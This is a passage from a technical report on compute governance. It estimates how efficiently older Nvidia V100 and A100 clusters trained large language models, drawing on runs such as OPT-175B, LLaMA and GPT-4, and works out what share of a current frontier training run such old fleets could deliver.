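Nvidia and Microsoft trained Megatron-Turing NLG on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer. They published speeds for groups of 2,240, 2,800 and 3,360 A100s. The largest group took 44.4 seconds per training step of about 3.9 million tokens, so training on all 270 billion tokens would take 35 days at that rate. The speed per chip fell from 126 TFLOP/s in the smallest group to 113 in the largest. Both speeds include repeated arithmetic. The table excludes it, so it lists 27% of the A100's peak speed for the largest group instead of 36%.

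Meta reported a total of 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2 70B but not the number of chips. The total equals exactly 35 days on 2,048 chips, the number Meta used for LLaMA 65B, so 2,048 is a reasonable guess. The guess doesn't affect the utilization figure, which is calculated from the total chip-hours.

Falcon 180B's developers trained it on the smaller 40 GB version of the A100, which they rented from Amazon. They reported using about 7 million chip-hours. If the true figure was between 6.5 and 7.5 million, utilization was between 45% and 52%.

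*ALLaM* (2024), which describes a lesser-known family of Arabic and English models, reports speeds of 135–167 TFLOP/s per chip on 128 to 1,024 A100s, or 43–54% of the rated speed. These speeds agree with the better A100 results, though they may include repeated arithmetic. An A100 cluster with fast links and good software can therefore do useful work at nearly half its rated speed while it is running.

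### Working out LLaMA's utilization

The published figures for LLaMA 65B are complete enough for a reader to repeat the calculation. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give the model 65.2 billion parameters and a training set of 1.4 trillion tokens. They used 2,048 A100s and put the duration at about 21 days. The first step is to find the useful work:

6 × 65.2 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens = 5.48 × 10^23 FLOP

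The next is to find what the chips would have done at full rated speed in the same time. Each A100 has a 16-bit rate of 312 TFLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2,048 × 312 × 10^12 × 21 × 86,400 = 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second gives a utilization of 47%.

Touvron and colleagues report a speed of about 380 tokens per second per chip, which provides a check. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is 149 TFLOP/s, or 48% of the rated speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.46% from the same speed. Its result is slightly higher probably because it includes the operations that compare tokens with one another, which the six-operation estimate leaves out. Adding them to the calculation above gives 49.6%.

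However, Touvron and colleagues calculated the 21 days from the training speed rather than from calendar records: 1.4 trillion tokens at 380 per second on each of 2,048 chips takes 20.8 days. Their figure of 1,022,362 chip-hours also works out to 20.8 days. The 47% therefore describes the cluster while it was training and excludes any time lost to failures.

Chip-hour figures for final training runs also leave out the experiments done beforehand. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the LLaMA models occupied 2,048 A100s for about five months and used 2,638 MWh. By their energy formula, that much electricity corresponds to about 6 million chip-hours. The final runs for all four LLaMA models total 1.77 million chip-hours, or 30% of that. A developer with a fixed stock of old chips would also have to find time for this preparatory work, unless it could copy a proven training recipe.

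### The estimate for GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) uses the same figure. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023, without naming its sources, that the run used about 25,000 A100s for 90–100 days.

At full rated speed, 25,000 A100s would complete 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 33% of that, which is plausible given the utilization of 27% for Megatron-Turing NLG and 35% for OPT-175B. SemiAnalysis blamed the low utilization partly on failures that forced restarts.

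A calculation from the model's size and training data gives nearly the same total. According to SemiAnalysis, about 280 billion of GPT-4's parameters were active for each token, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But these figures and the chip count come from the same report, so the match shows only that the report is internally consistent.

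The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with 20,000 chips, 80 days and 25% utilization, or 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP with 30,000 chips, 110 days and 45% utilization. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that A100s can complete a run above 10^25 FLOP, but only weak evidence of how efficiently they can do it.

### The OPT-175B logbook

The OPT-175B run is the best documented in the table. Meta trained the model to match GPT-3 in size and performance, and published a 114-page logbook in which its engineers recorded failures and decisions day by day.

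*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague 2022) summarizes a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, one of its engineers. A team of five had about 1,000 A100s for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days of continuous running, which left two months for design and testing. In the first month, they made about ten false starts. A bug in the code that split each layer's arithmetic across several chips wasted some of that work, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, university course notes that quote the logbook. The team then began a full-scale attempt, run 11, but abandoned it for a new version, run 12, which it restarted many times with different settings.

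*OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, dates the training from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, or 63 days. Zhang gives 56 days, perhaps because she left out the abandoned first attempt. According to the notes, the cluster spent 52–59% of the time on useful training.

Meta's paper *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports a speed of up to 147 TFLOP/s per chip, and Meta put the total computation at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP. This total is higher than the 3.2 × 10^23 in the table because it includes repeated arithmetic. At 147 TFLOP/s per chip, 992 chips need 34 days, and 1,024 chips need the 33 days that the team had planned for. The run therefore lost between 22 and 29 days.

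The OPT cluster's utilization was 19–21% over the whole 56 or 63 days, compared with 35% while it was training. Touvron and colleagues leave out this loss when they compare the energy use of OPT and LLaMA, because they assume that OPT took 34 days.

#### Hardware failures

Hardware problems caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues infer from the difference between these two numbers that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 14 hours.

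During a manual restart, the engineers paused the run and tested the servers to find the faulty ones. They took those servers out of the cluster and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. All the work since that checkpoint was lost. Typical log entries record a server failing about 1,950 steps into a run, or an engineer replacing two servers through the cloud provider's control panel.

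Few of the 100 server replacements in two months can have involved a dead A100, even though the cluster had only 124 servers in use at a time (assuming eight chips each). Errors that interrupt jobs are far more common than dead chips, as they were on Delta, and a bad cable or a chip that needs a reset will stop a large run just as a dead chip does.

The failures came in clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period, or about three a day. According to one entry, quoted by a reader in a forum thread begun by nharada, the cloud provider accidentally deleted the whole cluster while trying to replenish the spare servers.

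#### Loss spikes

The loss measures a model's prediction error and should fall as training proceeds. OPT-175B's loss repeatedly shot up and did not recover. The engineers found they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Each return discarded the training done since that checkpoint.

The engineers had to judge which checkpoint to use. They trained in FP16, which rounds very small numbers to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor to prevent this and lowers the factor whenever other numbers become too large for the format. The spikes tended to coincide with this factor collapsing toward zero and with a surge in the output of the model's last layer. The engineers therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the surge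 would die down.

The team also changed the method during the run. Early on, they lowered the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. Switching to a simpler training algorithm stopped progress, so they switched back. Resetting the scale factor by hand fixed some of the spikes but not all. A newer version of the training software reduced the surges and ran faster. A smaller model, with 66 billion parameters, was even less stable than the main one.

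Some of this trouble was avoidable. The A100 also supports BF16, which makes such collapses less likely, and Zhang said in her talk that not using it had been an oversight. The owner of a V100 cluster would not have that option, because the V100 does not support BF16.

#### The cost of the lost time

The logbook lists the cost of idle servers as $2,500 an hour. That appears to be for the whole cluster, since it comes to about $2.40 per chip. At that rate, the 22 to 29 lost days cost $1.3–1.7 million. Zhang and colleagues count the restarts but do not divide the lost time between hardware failures and loss spikes. They estimate that, with downtime, test runs and smaller models included, the project's total carbon emissions were roughly twice those of the final run alone.

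### Staff and spare chips

The OPT-175B run probably lost more time than most large runs. The next table converts several records to a common rate. The comparison is rough because some developers counted restarts and others counted only hardware failures.

| Run | Chips | Record | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | about 105 restarts in 63 days | 1.7 |
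| Acme, a research cluster | over 1,000 A100s | one failure every 1–2 days | up to 0.5–1.0 |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | 1–2 chip failures a week | 0.4–0.7 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 466 interruptions in 54 days | 0.5 |
| K2 | 480 GPUs | hardware problems almost every week | about 0.3 |

The figures for Acme and Llama 3 come from the survey. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open 176-billion-parameter model. Its training had one loss spike and needed less human intervention than OPT's, but its developers had earlier failed to train a large model stably on V100s.

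The chips in these training runs work in sync, so one failure usually stops all of them. A run on 25,000 A100s would stop about every two hours at a rate of 0.5 failures per 1,000 chip-days, and every 34 minutes at OPT's rate. If each restart took as long as OPT's manual restarts, a run of that size would make almost no progress.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that developers could train on millions of chips despite failures if they kept checkpoints in GPU memory, where saving and loading them takes much less time, so that runs recover faster. OPT's losses therefore reflect what a small team could manage with the tools of 2021, and a team with current software should do better on the same chips.

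Spare chips shorten the stops as well. OPT's team had access to 1,024 chips but trained on 992, leaving 32 chips, or four servers, unused. Zhang said the team learned that it had to hold some back. The developers of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, planned for this from the start. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), they kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use so that they could immediately replace a failed one and relaunch. The spares were 3% of all servers for OPT and 6% for K2. At the same proportions, a cluster training on 25,000 chips would need about 800 to 1,700 additional chips as spares.

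Cloud customers in 2021 could request a replacement server, but the owner of an old cluster today would have to supply its own spares. This is a minor burden for A100s, since keeping 6% of them as spares reduces computing power only slightly. The burden could be greater for V100s, because their owners may only have spares of the wrong version or memory size.

OPT's five engineers relied on the cloud provider to run the building, repair the servers and supply replacements. The engineers took turns on call and spent much of each day watching the loss and the state of the machines. An owner running its own old cluster would need people for both jobs. It would probably not need five engineers for every 1,000 chips, because diagnosing a loss spike takes much the same work at any scale.

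None of these records comes from a cluster that was old at the time. Nvidia launched the 80 GB A100 in November 2020, so OPT's chips were at most about a year old when training began. Many of the failures in the OPT run may have been early faults of a new installation. In a cluster of five-year-old A100s, the weakest parts would already have failed, but others could fail from wear or a hidden defect like Titan's.

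Training on new chips can also be difficult. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers of Nvidia's B200s, where some of the standard software did not yet support the version of CUDA that the chips needed. Speed also fell by 22% when the developers expanded the job from 16 servers to 60, until they changed how they divided the work. The A100's software is more mature, so an experienced team might find an old A100 cluster easier to start up than OPT's engineers did.

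### How these runs compare with current models

The capabilities of these models are now out of date. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, released in 2025. That is three times the estimate for GPT-4, 120 times that for LLaMA 65B and 210 times that for GPT-3. The gap in capability is larger than these ratios suggest, because better algorithms and data now produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, not much more than Falcon 180B.

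All seven runs exceed 10^22 FLOP, the proposed threshold at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring. Falcon 180B and GPT-4 also exceed 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for its proposed ban. Megatron-Turing NLG is below the ban threshold at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but counting repeated arithmetic raises its total to about 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

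Some of the machines that did this work are probably still running. They include Selene; Meta's Research SuperCluster, which did part of the training for Llama 2; and the Amazon servers that trained Falcon 180B, a run that used almost four times as much computing as the proposed ban would allow.

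## Experiments on number formats, memory and interconnect

The V100 has no BF16 circuits, and the A100 has BF16 but no FP8. Both chips can still train any model in a 16-bit format, so lacking the newer formats mainly makes training slower. The main exception is large-scale training in FP16, the V100's only 16-bit format. Two well-documented projects struggled to keep such runs stable.

### Range, precision and loss scaling

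A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with exponent bits that set the scale and fraction bits that set the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of values a format can represent, and more fraction bits narrow the gap between neighboring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest positive number | Next number above 1 | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
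| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.001 | V100 and later |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^-41 | 1.008 | A100 and later |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 | H100 and later |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 1.25 | H100 and later |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Blackwell |

During training, software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. Many gradients are tiny. Suppose one is 10^-8. FP16 rounds it to zero, and the parameter stays where it is. Loss scaling, which Meta's engineers used for OPT-175B, prevents this:

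1. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, before calculating the gradients. Every gradient grows by the same factor, so this one becomes 6.6 × 10^-4, which FP16 can store.
2. The software converts the gradient to FP32, a 32-bit format with a much wider range, and divides it by 65,536 to recover 10^-8.
3. It applies the update to a copy of the parameter that it keeps in FP32.

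A scaling factor that is too large causes overflow. With a factor of 65,536, a gradient of 1 becomes 65,536, which is just above FP16's maximum and turns into infinity. Most software then skips the update and lowers the factor. BF16 can store 10^-8 without scaling.

A single scaling factor may not suit every gradient. In a demonstration from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero in FP16 without scaling. Scaling by 65,536 still left 35.9% of them at zero, and the last one became nonzero only at a factor of about 270 million.

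### Large models in FP16

Researchers at Baidu and Nvidia developed this method when the V100 was new. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on V100s and matched the accuracy of FP32 training without changing any settings. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but with a scaling factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32.

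"Mixed Precision Training" used a Mandarin speech model to show why the FP32 copy of the parameters matters. About 5% of the model's gradients were too small for FP16, and applying updates directly to FP16 parameters cut its accuracy by 80%. Even an update that FP16 can store may be lost, because adding it to an FP16 parameter more than about 2,000 times as large leaves the parameter unchanged. The speech model had 215 million parameters, about 1/800 as many as GPT-3, so these experiments are weak evidence about large language models.

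BigScience, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, tried the method at a much larger scale. The job script for its 104-billion-parameter trial model requests 128 servers with four 32 GB V100s each, or 512 chips. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the team spent several months on the trial, but the loss kept diverging, meaning it rose and did not recover.

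*BLOOM* suggests that the training instability came from FP16's narrow range, which is exceeded by multiplying 256 by 256. The BLOOM team then trained the model in BF16 on A100s, and the instability disappeared.

The team changed the chip, the model and other settings along with the number format, so the switch was not a controlled experiment. One of the project's engineers writes in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* that starting from smaller random parameter values was probably also crucial to BLOOM's stability.

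*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) also supports BF16, finding that it matched FP32 on image, speech, language and recommendation models with no change of settings. But BF16 training can still diverge, as 18 of 188 short runs of a small language model did in *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024).

GPT-3 is the best evidence that a V100 cluster can train a large model. OpenAI's chips averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s each, well above the V100's FP32 limit of 15.7 TFLOP/s, so much of the arithmetic must have been in FP16. Meta also finished OPT-175B in FP16, after many restarts. The owner of a V100 cluster therefore risks losing weeks or months to instability, but FP16 does not rule out a run of GPT-3's size.

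Moving the least stable calculations to FP32 would reduce the risk but make training much slower. The V100 is about eight times slower in FP32 than in FP16, so moving a tenth of the arithmetic would lengthen a run by about 70%.

### Training in FP8 and FP4

The range of FP8 is so narrow that developers usually divide each matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale factor. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) recommends this method for the H100's generation and notes that developers have used it for the large models DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2 and Ling 2.0. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the H100 has to apply the scale factors in separate steps, whereas Blackwell chips have circuits for one such format.

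According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek first tested FP8 by training models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and their loss was less than 0.25% worse than with BF16. It then used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon 180B's developers had already completed a slightly larger run on A100s, which don't support FP8, so a run of this size is possible without it.

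FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale factor. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia also kept about 15% of the network in higher precision and mixed the numbers within blocks to reduce the error caused by outliers. It rounded gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average.

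Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues refined the recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). Nvidia used the original recipe for a much larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The table compares the results.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Loss in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% worse than FP8 |
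| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% worse than BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% worse than BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% worse than BF16 |

These gaps have little effect on most tests. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did somewhat worse on coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%.

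Nvidia took copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra at three points in its training run and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The figure of 0.4% is less direct than the others because Nvidia did not train a second model entirely in BF16. The original run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

Training entirely in FP4 still fails. When Agrusa and colleagues used FP4 for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, so a short test could have missed the problem. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) also reports consistent instabilities in formats with block scale factors, and ways to reduce them.

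Older chips can reproduce the results of 4-bit formats but not their speed. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes tests in which software rounded numbers to four bits and a version of Huawei's Ascend 910B then multiplied them in BF16. The loss was the same as on a chip with 4-bit circuits.

Short number formats can also save memory and network traffic on chips that cannot calculate in them. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) applies this idea to the H100's generation of chips, which have no FP4 circuits. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek rounds some parameters to FP4, then expands them to FP8 for calculation without further loss of precision. An A100 could expand them to BF16, which can represent every FP4 value exactly, but the conversions would take time.

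### The speed gap beyond the 16-bit ratio

On paper, FP8 doubles the speed of an H100 or B200, and FP4 makes a B200 four times as fast as in BF16. Real runs gain less, because some of the work stays in 16 bits. If matrix arithmetic took all the time and 16% of it stayed in BF16, running the rest four times as fast would speed up the whole run by a factor of 2.7:

1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4) = 2.7

Converting numbers and calculating scale factors reduce the gain further. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16. Nvidia's standard FP4 software raised this to 27,600 (1.5 times the BF16 speed), and Hu's fastest version reached 37,900 (2.0 times). The next table applies these ratios to the B200.

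| Newer chip and format | A100s needed to match it | V100s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| H100, FP8, rated speed | 6.3 | 16 |
| B200, 16-bit | 7.2 | 18 |
| B200, FP8, rated speed | 14 | 36 |
| B200, FP4, rated speed | 29 | 72 |
| B200, FP4, with Hu's measured gains | 11–15 | 26–36 |

DeepSeek-V3's training run suggests that the FP8 figures are also too high for real runs. It took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. That works out to an average of about 330 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, only 2.2 times the A100's speed in the LLaMA 65B run. The comparison understates what FP8 can do, because a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 is harder to run efficiently than LLaMA, but 2.2 is still far below the rated factor of 6.3.

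A reasonable estimate is that the new formats widen the gap between old and new chips by a further factor of 1.5 to 2 in practice. Measuring chips in 16-bit H100-equivalents therefore overvalues the old ones by up to about a factor of two when the newer ones train in FP8 or FP4.

### Eight-bit integers on the A100

The A100 may be able to recover part of this loss. It doesn't support FP8, but it processes 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice its 16-bit rate. Integers are evenly spaced, so a single outlier can cause many small numbers to be rounded to zero. INT8 training therefore needs separate scale factors for small blocks of numbers.

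*Jetfire* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used blocks of 32 by 32 numbers to train language models with up to 774 million parameters. The loss was no worse than in 16-bit training. Layers ran up to 1.42 times as fast, but narrow layers ran only 1.07 times as fast. Those speeds come from the RTX 4090, a consumer card newer than the A100. The paper also tested the RTX 3090, which belongs to the A100's generation, but not the A100 itself.

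*Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (2025) reports a 1.57-times speedup in fine-tuning. Accuracy also seems to be no obstacle at small scale. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) compared block-scaled INT8 and FP8 on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and found a slightly lower loss with INT8 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The most direct test on A100s is in *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023), which fine-tuned two small language models on a system with eight A100s.

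If these gains carried over to large models, an A100 would do the work of about one and a half A100s running in BF16. That would offset much of the H100's advantage from FP8. But the largest model tested has a twentieth of LLaMA 65B's parameters, and problems with short formats tend to appear in large models and long runs. The V100 would not benefit, because its tensor cores do not support INT8.

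### FP16 in reinforcement learning

FP16's extra precision can help in reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. BF16's coarser rounding increases this mismatch, which can destabilize training.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested this on eight A100s. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. With a standard algorithm in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed. The best BF16 method reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%. On a mathematics competition, FP16 scored 39% and the best BF16 method 34%. FP16 also trained more stably on models with 14 billion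 and 30 billion parameters.

*Relax* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from FP16 for a 4-billion-parameter model on eight H800s. FP16 cut the mismatch by a factor of 7.7 and sped up early learning, but the final scores were about equal.

The V100's lack of BF16 therefore probably doesn't hinder reinforcement learning on models of this size, although neither group tested V100s. Qi and colleagues warn that FP16's limited range could cause overflows again in extremely large models.

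### Software for the V100

Nvidia dropped support for the V100 in CUDA 13.0 in August 2025. It had warned of this in the release notes for CUDA 12.9, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, developers cannot compile programs for the V100 with the new version, so those who write for it must stay on CUDA 12.9 and the series 580 driver. Nvidia will maintain that driver, which connects the software to the chip, until mid-2028.

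PyTorch, the library that most AI developers use, is phasing out the V100 more gradually. PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* records that version 2.8, from August 2025, restored V100 support in one of its main builds. Version 2.11, from 2026, removed it again. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that Nvidia's library of neural-network routines had dropped the V100, so PyTorch could not update that library while supporting the chip. A build for the older CUDA 12.6 still supports the V100.

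Attention is the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, and FlashAttention speeds it up by moving less data to and from memory. The standard version of FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, needs an A100 or newer, so it does not run on the V100. FlashAttention-3, from July 2024, targets the H100's generation, and the fourth version adds optimizations for Blackwell, according to *Full-Stack FP4* (2026). V100 owners can use other memory-saving attention code in PyTorch, but they miss most of these improvements.

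Keeping the old versions requires no license fees, only engineering time to adapt new models to them. After mid-2028, owners will also stop getting security fixes for the driver. Some outside developers still support the V100. Rust Blog's *Raising the baseline for the nvptx64-nvidia-cuda target* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the V100's generation would become the oldest supported by the Rust programming language's compiler for Nvidia chips. The A100 has none of these problems yet, and PyTorch 2.11 supports it in every build.

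### Memory needed to hold a model

BigScience budgeted 18 bytes of memory per parameter for its V100 trial: 2 for the 16-bit copy, 4 for the FP32 copy, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the optimizer state. The optimizer state consists of running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update. At 18 bytes each, 104 billion parameters take up 1,872 GB. The table gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold this data for several model sizes, not counting memory for intermediate results.

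| Model size | Memory (GB) | V100 16 GB | V100 32 GB | A100 40 GB | A100 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1,260 | 79 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| 176 billion (BLOOM) | 3,168 | 198 | 99 | 80 | 40 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 12,078 | 755 | 378 | 302 | 151 |
| 1 trillion | 18,000 | 1,125 | 563 | 450 | 225 |

Real clusters need more than the minimum amount of memory. BigScience set aside 128 V100s, with 4,096 GB of memory in total, for each copy of its 104-billion-parameter model. This was more than twice the minimum of 59 chips. Its software divided the model's layers into 16 or 32 groups, and 16 groups of four chips, or 64 in total, did not have enough memory. For BLOOM, BigScience used 48 A100s per copy and filled about 60 GB of memory on each.

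Many owners of older chips have enough memory for a very large model, but their chips are far too slow to train it. The 1,500 V100s at Rensselaer, if they are 32 GB versions, could hold a model with a trillion parameters. Training such a model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed of the V100s that trained GPT-3, the 563 chips needed to hold the model would take about 270 years to train it, and all 1,500 would take about 100.

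Small memories also waste some of that speed, because developers have to divide the layers among more groups of chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another. With p groups and a step divided into m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

BLOOM's A100s formed 12 groups, and the V100s in the earlier trial formed 32. If each step were divided into 64 pieces in both cases, the A100s would be idle 15% of the time and the V100s 33%. More elaborate schedules reduce this idle time.

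### Link speed and scaling

Developers can also split each layer's matrices across several chips. The chips then combine their partial results twice per layer when they process the text, and twice more when they calculate gradients. Hugging Face advises against doing this across servers without a very fast network.

BLOOM has 70 layers, and each passes on 14,336 numbers per token. If four chips share every layer, each chip must send about 25 GB for every 2,048 tokens. The table compares the time needed to send this data with the time needed for the arithmetic, assuming the links run at full speed and the chips run at 150 TFLOP/s (A100) and 50 TFLOP/s (V100).

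| Chip and link | Speed each way (GB/s) | Sending data (s) | Arithmetic (s) | Sending as a share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, NVLink | 300 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 2% |
| A100, PCIe | 32 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 21% |
| A100, BLOOM's network between servers | 6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 110% |
| V100, NVLink | 150 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 2% |
| V100, PCIe | 16 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 14% |

NVLink is fast enough on both the V100 and the A100. The V100 loses less speed than the A100 on PCIe, because its slower arithmetic leaves more time for data transfer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, whose NVLink ran at 400 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with 600 GB/s on the A100. The network between servers is more limiting than NVLink, so developers usually split individual layers across chips only within a server. Between servers, they pass results from one group of layers to the next and combine gradients once per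 step, which requires less data transfer.

Large A100 clusters have scaled well when divided in this way. BigScience reports about 150 TFLOP/s per chip for BLOOM on 384 A100s. Meta reached 147 for OPT-175B on 992 chips and 149 in a separate run on 2,048, and the tests on Perlmutter reached 151 on 4,096. The models and software differed, and the OPT-175B figure includes repeated arithmetic. The BLOOM figure probably does too, since its total of about 1 million chip-hours works out to only 103 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, or 33% of the rated speed.

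Megatron-Turing NLG is a cleaner test because Nvidia and Microsoft timed the same model on different numbers of A100s. Increasing the number of chips by 50%, from 2,240 to 3,360, raised the total speed by about 35%, a scaling efficiency of 90% (1.35 / 1.5).

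## Calculating the share of a current frontier run that the old fleet could deliver

The records of past training runs give a realistic range for utilization, which makes it possible to convert the number of surviving chips into an amount of training. For 10,000 A100s at 40% utilization over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), multiplying chips, rated speed, utilization and time gives:

10,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

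That is about half the estimate for GPT-4. With the same utilization and run length, 100,000 A100s yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and a million yield 1.1 × 10^27. At 30% utilization, 100,000 V100s yield 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The 30% figure assumes better software than OpenAI had in 2020. At GPT-3's 20% utilization, the total would be 2.2 × 10^25.

### How large current frontier runs are

Leading developers rarely publish how much computation their training runs use, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates by outsiders. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was the one that trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

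This estimate is shaky. Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from its previous model. Epoch also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At full 16-bit speed, that much chip time would produce 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the two estimates imply 57% utilization. None of the A100 runs from 2020 to 2023 came close to that. Either xAI did some of the work in FP8, or the FLOP estimate is too high. At 40% utilization in 16 bits, the run would have used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

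Several sources suggest that a 2026 frontier run uses about 10^27 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP for its Mythos model. Greenblatt inferred this from the company's total supply of computing power, not from anything Anthropic said about the run.

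Trend estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a slower trend of 3.5-fold a year and uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026.

The calculations below use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a frontier run in 2025 and 10^27 for one in 2026. Either figure could easily be off by a factor of three. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, gives even estimates marked "confident" a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. The range is a factor of ten for estimates based on weaker inputs such as leaks, and a factor of 31 for speculative ones.

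### What one owner or one country could deliver

The table applies this calculation to the kinds of fleets inspectors might have to consider. It assumes the chips run for 100 days, at 40% utilization for A100s and 30% for V100s.

| Fleet | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Share of Grok 4's run | Share of a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
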